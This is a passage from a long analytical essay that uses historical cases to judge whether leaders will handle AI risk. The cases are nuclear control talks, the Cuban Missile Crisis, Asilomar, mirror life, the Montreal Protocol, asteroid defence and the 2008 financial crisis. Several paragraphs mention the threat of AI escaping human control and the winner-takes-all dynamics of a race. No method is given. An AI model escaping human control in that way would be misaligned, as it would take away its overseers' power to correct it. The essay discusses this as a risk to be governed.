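In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the American government a report on the political consequences of the bomb. They predicted that other countries would catch up within a few years, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi, Compton and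 Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition, which probably never reached President Harry Truman before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of why scientists had so little influence on these decisions. Burja and Lerangis argue that people who want to reliably affect decisions must be the ones making them. Langosco accepts only the weaker lesson that they need to understand the institutions they are trying to influence. Vannevar Bush's career fits either lesson. He too had foreseen an arms race, and he could make his case directly to the Secretary of War and the president. In September 1945 he told Truman that sharing scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union would give little away, because the real secrets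 lay in how to build the bomb, and that a secret race could lead to "a very unhappy world".

Leaders took the idea of international control seriously. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, created a commission to control atomic energy. Two months later an American committee, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any national plant of that kind would break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

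The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the commission in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the details of control later. At the end of the year the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

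The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. Each side proposed an order that protected itself and left the other exposed. Developers in a race face a similar problem when neither dares to stop first.

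Other disagreements made a settlement even less likely. Most members of the United Nations then sided with the United States, so Soviet leaders had reason to think the United States would control an authority without a veto. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and might have rejected any plan that left him without one. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

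This failure is hard to blame on ignorance, because the president and his advisers knew that the bomb was dangerous, had heard accurate predictions of an arms race and had a detailed plan within a year of Hiroshima. Sinick thought the main obstacle to climate policy was bad incentives rather than difficult arguments, and the same seems true of nuclear weapons. His optimism about AI is therefore justified only if leaders can trust each other or verify each other's actions, as well as understand the danger.

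Later agreements achieved some of what the Baruch Plan had not. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them in 2026, partly because of a 1968 treaty in which most other countries promised not to build any. But this treaty limited the spread of weapons that already existed in large numbers, and countries had more than twenty years to negotiate it. They may not get a second chance to reach an agreement if AI escapes human control.

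### The record since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Sinick said that he, and probably many people in the armed forces, would have expected many more nuclear attacks by 2013. This record made him more optimistic about humanity in general. He treated it as one of several reasons to expect a better outcome than might seem likely, not as a direct analogy for AI.

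Eighty-one years of restraint is real evidence, but it can rule out only fairly high risks. If the chance of nuclear war each year had been p, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would have been

(1 − p)⁸¹.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 3 percent, the chance of a peace as long as the one so far would be about 8 percent, so that peace would be surprising. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance would be 44 percent and the peace unremarkable, but the chance of war over a century would still be 63 percent. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimates the yearly risk, based partly on seven decades of known failures. She stresses that her estimate is a judgement, because nobody can calculate the failure rate of such a complicated system.

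The most dangerous known episode began in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's military chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had dozens of smaller nuclear weapons and might have used them against an invading army. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. On 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some Soviet accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

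Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended the crisis the next day. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Both men deserve credit for accepting an embarrassing compromise under pressure to fight. In 1963 their governments set up a direct communications link and banned most nuclear tests. But their decisions had caused the crisis, and they did not control everything that happened during it.

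False alarms have been dangerous too. In November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because of data from a training exercise. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not yet be sure. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the error. If Petrov had reported a real attack, nothing would have launched automatically, but Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

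In the 2013 discussion, one participant argued that relatively low-ranking people had prevented nuclear war by keeping alarming information from their superiors. One example was the Korean War, in which radio monitors heard Soviet pilots swearing in Russian. That example is weaker, because senior American officials knew about the pilots and kept quiet themselves, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war. Arkhipov, a submarine officer, and Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, fit the argument better. If the world survived because of them, its survival is weak evidence that presidents and party leaders are rational.

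Leaders can still claim some credit for systems that required a person to confirm an alarm before anyone acted on it. The participant doubted that the same pattern would save people from a dangerous AI, because many more people would first need to understand the danger. An officer can recognise an improbable missile attack more easily than an engineer can recognise that a well-behaved AI has the wrong goals.

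Sinick examined the Cuban Missile Crisis for MIRI and concluded that policy-makers had made many poor decisions before and during it. He wrote that their conduct was evidence against elites handling AI well, even if the chance of all-out nuclear war had been only about 1 percent. Policy-makers have had little personal reason to act on climate change, but those in 1962 had strong reason to avoid a war that could have killed them and their families.

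If all-out war would have killed 300 million people, a 1 percent chance of it was as bad, on average, as the certain death of 3 million. Leaders who responded near-optimally to the danger would not have taken such a risk over missiles in Cuba when the United States already had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Kennedy himself put the chance of war much higher, at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. MIRI warned that Sinick's conclusion was a guess from a shallow investigation.

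## Recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and asteroids

Sinick's optimism has better support in cases where scientists warned of a danger and people acted before it caused a catastrophe. Sinick looked briefly at one such case, damage to the ozone layer, which MIRI thought policy-makers might have solved with "surprising swiftness". MIRI also listed genetic engineering and near-Earth asteroids among the cases researchers could study next.

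### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer in other animals. The next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that this might be dangerous. The objection annoyed Berg, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

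In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method for combining DNA from any two organisms. The biologists who heard him were excited, but voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which in July 1974 called for a pause in some experiments, such as adding genes from cancer viruses to bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce the pause, and some scientists disagreed with it, but Grace found that everyone complied.

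The pause gave scientists time to organise a conference, which they held in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (Greenfieldboyce, 2025) reports that about 150 scientists attended, along with a few lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed to resume research under rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Laboratories would use physical barriers such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms. For riskier work, they would also use weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. A few experiments would remain off limits.

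The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, made rules of this kind a condition of its grants in 1976. It began to relax them within three years, as scientists learned more about the risks, and by 2015 the rules placed few limits on research.

The pause began about a year after Boyer's talk, and the NIH had rules in place about two years after that. The pause delayed promising research, and the rules added equipment and paperwork. Biologists working on recombinant DNA had the most to lose, and their own leaders had asked for the restraint. Berg thought the scientists' openness won them a great deal of public trust.

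The scientists also had selfish reasons to act. Many feared the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last evening of the conference, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. His talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Companies later followed the rules voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

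### Whether Asilomar deserves its reputation

Biologists now widely agree that recombinant DNA research is fairly safe, though they disagree about whether scientists could have known this in 1975. Grace does not treat the false alarm as a failure of judgement, because a small chance of a very large catastrophe can justify precautions. The rules also improved laboratory safety when scientists with little training in handling microbes were entering the field.

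But we cannot learn from a danger that never existed whether the precautions would have worked. In Grace's example, organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

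It is also unclear whether the biologists would have stopped permanently if the evidence had looked worse. Berg and two other leading biologists noticed that colleagues tended to consider their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the first objection, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been affected. A significant minority at Asilomar believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

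Some critics object that a small circle made decisions for everyone. The organising committee had the authority to write the recommendations itself and hoped to avoid a vote. Participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly supported the recommendations, but the committee kept editing the text afterwards. Henry Bourne, drawing on accounts by Boyer and another pioneer, Stanley Cohen, alleged that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to vote honestly. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuses. The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, believed the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions.

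Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived these disputes. Cobb (2025) wrote in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that people who use insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar, since engineered microbes now make the drug. Alexander Capron, who attended in 1975, recalled in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that concern about danger had prompted the meeting, but that most participants were more interested in how exciting the work would be. An anniversary essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that self-governance may preserve scientists' freedom in the short run but has bred distrust over time.

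Asilomar is good evidence that eminent scientists can notice a new danger, stop work and persuade their rivals to stop too, but weaker evidence that they will prepare for a distant danger. Baltimore said participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with experiments that were already possible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* describes this kind of self-governance as rare and identifies only six cases somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar and Szilard's campaign for secrecy.

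### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to repeat Asilomar's success with a danger that is still years away. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise it, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop it. It could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species.

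Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to the creation of mirror life on 12 December 2024 and published a 299-page technical report on the danger. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. They thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade.

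Institutions have responded quickly to the risk of mirror organisms, considering that the technology does not yet exist. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for work aimed at creating such organisms, according to ECOticias. In October, Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

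The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, describes the steps that followed. In March 2026 a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States classified creating mirror organisms as dangerous research and barred federal funding for it. Scientists met again in Singapore at the end of September. There is still no binding global ban, and many of the funding restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

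This is close to what Sinick predicted. The experts closest to the danger recognised it years ahead, gave up a goal some of them had held, and persuaded a government to act within two years. But awareness took much longer to lead to action than these dates suggest. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* traces the first warnings to 1992, and the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects since then, some as recently as 2019.

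Scientists have also given up very little so far by holding back. No known group is trying to build a mirror organism, and one would have few uses. But mirror molecules are valuable as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so scientists disagree about how much of the research leading towards a mirror bacterium they should give up. The hardest dispute is about the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, so a mirror version could make useful mirror proteins, but it would also supply one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if scientists never put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror proteins, wants the limit set well short of a mirror bacterium, because crossing a limit set just before disaster would put the world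 at risk.

The danger is uncertain. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. The Singapore commentary replies that antibiotics work much less well in patients whose immune systems do not respond. Researchers can't settle the question by building the organism, so they are testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules.

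The time available may also shrink. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell that grew and divided for a few generations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in January that sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. If he is right, whether the biologists' restraint holds will depend partly on whether AI companies also show restraint.

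### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer posed a harder problem, because companies were already making money from the chemicals that damaged it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that the gases would drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet light. There the light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy ozone through two reactions:

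Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

Americans acted on this theory before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer. Many shoppers stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in them. Replacing CFCs in spray cans was easy because pumps and other gases worked well enough. Companies fought wider limits. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, argued that the theory was unproven, but promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard. Around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, DuPont largely abandoned its search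 for substitutes.

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The discovery of the ozone hole alarmed governments that were already negotiating. On 16 September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) note in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* that researchers now agree human-made chemicals are its primary cause. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and most rich countries stopped making them by 1996.

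DuPont had several reasons to change its mind. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it was one of just five producers in the United States. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation guaranteed a market for them. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. A ban would move customers from CFCs, which anyone could make, to substitutes, where DuPont had a lead. The company also feared that the United States might restrict CFCs alone, and it preferred a treaty that bound its European rivals too. It still opposed a complete phase-out until March 1988, when an expert panel reported that ozone had thinned over much of the northern hemisphere as well. Less than two weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

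President Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation, and his officials disagreed about the treaty. Newspapers reported that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats, sunglasses and sunscreen instead. But the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of almost $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would be nearly $1.4 trillion, or about $65 for every dollar spent. Reagan, who had had a skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985, approved a strong negotiating position in June 1987.

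By the agency's estimate for acting alone, the United States was better off cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, which was the reverse of Miller's race. It had good reasons to want other countries to join, but it did not need to trust them or wait for them.

The treaty reduced any temptation for other countries to stay out. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so those countries risked losing both suppliers and customers. China and India joined after the 1990 agreement created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The Secretariat's head said that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

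The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization sponsors the assessments with the UN Environment Programme. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next full report as scheduled for the end of 2026. In November 2026 scientists expected the hole to recover by the 2070s, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

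A single year shows little about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trap the cold air in which ozone breaks down. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with as much ozone-depleting material in the air as in 2000.

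The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent of them would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) concludes that these leaks are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with spacecraft debris, these leaks could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

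Scientists can find such problems by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they noticed that one CFC was disappearing more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. A government that cheated on an AI agreement would leave no such trace in the atmosphere.

Whether the response was swift is a matter of judgement. Thirteen years is quick for a treaty that imposes costs on almost every country. Governments have moved much more slowly on climate change, where substitutes are more expensive and far more industries would have to change. But DuPont could have developed its substitutes years earlier. The delay was tolerable because CFCs destroy ozone over decades and the damage is reversible. Thirteen years would be far too long on Amodei's timeline for dangerous AI.

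### Asteroids

Muehlhauser included asteroids among his examples of effective action by elites. Scientists became much more worried about asteroids after 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In July 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth, which made the danger easy to imagine. In 1998 NASA told Congress that it would find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal about three years late, and by 2025 astronomers had found roughly 95 percent of them.

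Finding an asteroid does not move it, but astronomers can then calculate its path. None of the large ones they know about will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Suppose that an asteroid of this size strikes about once every 500,000 years and would kill a quarter of today's 8 billion people. The average toll would be

2 billion ÷ 500,000 = 4,000 deaths a year.

If astronomers have ruled out impacts from 95 percent of these asteroids, the expected toll over the coming century falls to about 200 deaths a year. The search was very good value, since NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on it as late as 2009.

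In 2005 Congress then required NASA to look for smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region. NASA had to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. It missed the deadline, mainly because Congress had not provided enough money, and by 2025 it still knew of fewer than half of them. By then its planetary defence budget had risen to more than $200 million a year. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope designed for the search, by 2028. The telescope will cost over $1 billion.

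The agency has also shown that it can push an asteroid off course. On 26 September 2022 its DART mission, which cost about $325 million, crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as its minimum for success. With enough warning, a similar push could make a dangerous asteroid miss the Earth. Engineers could practise on a harmless asteroid, whereas AI developers cannot practise on a superintelligence that might escape.

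Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid, about 60 metres wide, on 27 December 2024. By late January 2025 astronomers thought it had more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. An international network of observatories had agreed to alert governments at that threshold, and it sent the alert. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest the agency had ever given for an object of that size, and then fell almost to zero within a week.

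The probability rose and then fell because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could pass, not because the astronomers had made a mistake. At first they knew only that it would cross somewhere along a very long line. If that line was a million kilometres long and every point on it was equally likely, the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, would cover 1.3 percent of it. If new observations shortened the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth was still on it, the chance would be 3.2 percent. Once they shortened it enough to exclude the Earth, the chance would drop to almost nothing. Because governments had agreed on the method and the threshold beforehand, nobody had to persuade them to take the warning seriously. AI researchers have no comparable method for turning new evidence into a probability that people accept.

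No industry profits from letting an asteroid hit the Earth, and no country would gain an advantage over its rivals by refusing to look for one. Carl Sagan worried that a state able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it, but a state that wanted a weapon would find nuclear missiles far cheaper and easier to aim. The missed 2020 deadline therefore counts against Sinick's stronger claim, because Congress did much less than a near-optimal response would require, even though the solution was cheap and nobody opposed it.

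### Where AI fits the pattern

In all three cases, restraint or prevention required little sacrifice compared with the harm people feared. The biologists gave up some experiments for a few months, DuPont gave up a product but could sell replacements, and asteroid defence takes about 1 percent of NASA's budget. Restraint in AI would require a far larger sacrifice, because the companies building data centres would lose much of the return on their investment if governments halted development for long. A short pause would cost them less, but nobody has agreed on what an AI company would have to prove before it resumed work on superintelligence, whereas the biologists could end their pause once they had agreed on containment rules.

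AI is closer to these precedents in the number of parties involved. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and most of them are American or Chinese. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, thought agreement was easier in 1975 because biology was a small field. He also suspected that competition and commercial pressure would make a similar consensus harder to reach today, and both are intense in AI. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common ground with the public before commercial interests become involved. In AI, companies were already leading the research by the time political leaders took the danger seriously.

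The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for the research. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no single funder has that power over them. The nearest equivalent may be the few manufacturers of advanced AI chips, whose products every leading developer needs. Governments could enforce limits through their control over chip sales, but the manufacturers profit from selling as many chips as they can.

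Eminent scientists led the campaigns on recombinant DNA and ozone. In 2015 Grace considered this an important difference from AI, whose researchers rarely led efforts to reduce its risks. That difference has become much smaller since Hinton and Bengio began to warn of extinction. The danger from AI is still much harder to measure than an ozone hole or an asteroid's path. Researchers can test what a model can do, but they cannot measure the chance that a more capable one will escape human control, and well-informed people's estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

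AI differs most in how much someone could gain by refusing to cooperate. A biologist who ignored the moratorium might have published a paper first, but would have angered the whole field. A country that kept making CFCs would have saved a little money. In the race Miller describes, the winner takes control of everything.

DuPont's reversal suggests one way to shrink that prize. The company supported limits once it had substitutes to sell. If Bengio's LawZero or a frontier developer designed AI that was demonstrably safer and nearly as useful, its owner would have a commercial reason to support a ban on the dangerous kind. DuPont needed about five years and the prospect of regulation to develop its substitutes, and its chemists knew from the start what a safe substitute would have to do.

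## The financial crisis, climate change and COVID-19

People also warned of the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and a pandemic like COVID-19, but governments did much less about these dangers than about CFCs. Leaders may fail to act on a warning because they do not believe it, because acting would leave them worse off, or because they need the help of others who refuse. Better evidence might convince leaders who do not believe a warning, but it would not change the behavior of those who already believe it and benefit from ignoring it.

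### Brooksley Born and derivatives

Before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not afford them. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world, a process called securitisation. Banks and insurers also bet on these securities through derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which firms were about to fail, and firms largely stopped lending to each other.

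Brooksley Born had worried about derivatives ten years earlier. She headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small American agency that oversees futures markets. Companies traded many derivatives privately, or "over the counter", so regulators could not see who owed what to whom. At a meeting in April 1998, she asked other senior officials whether the government was monitoring this trade well enough. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, quotes handwritten notes of the meeting. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, replied that the financial industry was "petrified" of her agency's involvement. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, feared that the business would move to London.

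They also had a legal argument. American law required most futures contracts to trade on exchanges, so if Born's agency decided that private derivatives were futures, courts might refuse to enforce contracts worth trillions of dollars. This was a reason for care, but on 7 May her agency only asked for public comments on whether its rules needed changing (CFTC, 1998). Rubin, Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission declared "grave concerns" the same day. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group, Rubin's deputy Lawrence Summers had reportedly phoned Born beforehand and told her that 13 bankers in his office expected her to cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War.

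The Treasury then proposed a law to stop Born's agency from acting. She said in July that it would be "irresponsible" to give in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Presses Ahead With Derivatives Probe, Defying Fed* (1998). In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve organised a $3.6 billion private rescue. Born's *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management L.P.* (1998) said that the fund had reportedly borrowed about 100 times its capital. Its lenders had more reason than anyone to check its finances, but apparently did not know how much it had borrowed from others. Born warned that such unlimited borrowing might pose "grave dangers to our economy".

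In October Congress responded by barring her agency from acting for six months. Born left the government in 1999, and a law passed in 2000 exempted private derivatives from almost all oversight. POGO reports that the contracts outstanding worldwide grew from $95 trillion that year to $673 trillion in June 2008. (These figures are the contracts' face value, which is far larger than the money at risk.) The insurer AIG had $79 billion of exposure to mortgage-related products through derivatives when the government rescued it.

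Born had warned about hidden debts, not house prices, so popular accounts exaggerate when they credit her with predicting the crisis. Even strict rules on derivatives would have left many bad mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official American inquiry on which Born served, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that leaders in finance and government had ignored warnings. Four of its ten members dissented, and three of them pointed out that countries with different rules also had housing bubbles. Her treatment is therefore better evidence of how senior officials respond to an unwelcome warning than of what would have happened if they had listened.

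Greenspan had worried in 2005 that investors were underestimating risks, but the crisis was much broader than anything he had imagined, according to Reuters' *Former Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan says he's "shocked"*. In October 2008 he told Congress that he had made a "mistake" in assuming banks would lend carefully to avoid ruining their own shareholders, according to CBS News' *Greenspan*. Sinick relied on a similar idea when he argued that people will prevent an AI catastrophe because it would harm them too. Rubin gave a different explanation, telling the inquiry that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's resistance was insurmountable.

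### Whether Wall Street knew

The financial crisis was mainly a failure of incentives if bankers knew that the housing market would crash and kept selling mortgage securities anyway. If they expected house prices to keep rising, it was also a failure of belief. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by studying what people in the business did with their own homes, because a banker might earn a bonus by selling bad mortgages but not by overpaying for a house.

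The study sampled 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors at firms such as Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Lehman Brothers. One comparison group was 400 financial analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders, worked for similar firms and also had rising incomes during the boom. The other was 400 lawyers of similar age in the same places, none of them specialists in property law. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

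If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. In 2005, they made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts was statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers was not. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California than in New York, where the bubble was much smaller.

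The managers also lost money by trading. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. By this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them, which is hard to explain if the sellers knew the whole market was about to fall.

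The managers might have protected themselves in ways that property records would not show, such as betting against housebuilders' shares, although such bets were expensive and imperfect. They also did not have subprime mortgages themselves, so they could have known that those loans were bad and still expected house prices in general to hold up. And a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. Even so, the results are strong evidence that insiders did not generally see the crash coming.

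The managers were not elites, but their superiors seem to have made similar mistakes. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that bank chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and lost heavily on them. Executives still had little reason to look for evidence that their banks would fail, because they were growing rich from the business. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives of Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those of Lehman Brothers about $1 billion.

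The heads of leading AI companies have publicly said that their products might cause human extinction, whereas few bankers said before 2007 that theirs might wreck the economy. The 2008 crisis is therefore a better guide to how executives and officials behave when they dismiss AI risk than to how people behave when they build AI while fearing it.

### MIRI's small but significant challenge

Jonah Sinick examined the financial crisis for MIRI and called the poor decisions before it "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI risk successfully. The crisis cost Americans an estimated $13 trillion. It hurt most businesses and workers, apparently including many people in power, who had failed to recognise the problem and cooperate to prevent it.

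Sinick thought the reasons leaders had neglected earlier risks could also apply to AI. Some leaders had been overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, as when Summers and others ignored Born's warnings. No existing agency was responsible for some of the risks, so officials could assume that somebody else would deal with them. He expected people who considered AI risk large to act, because otherwise they would die. People who considered it small might agree that someone should deal with it but leave the work to others.

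The evidence for overconfidence has become stronger since Sinick wrote, because the securitisation study appeared the following year. His point about responsibility is weaker. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Federal Reserve had the power to set sensible standards for mortgages and did not use it. Born did think that derivatives were her job, but Congress took that job away from her. Relying on others to prevent a crisis may have been a subtler and more important form of the problem. A commenter on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* described traders who felt free to be reckless because they assumed that the monetary authorities had already learned to prevent recessions, while Greenspan was relying on the traders' employers to be careful.

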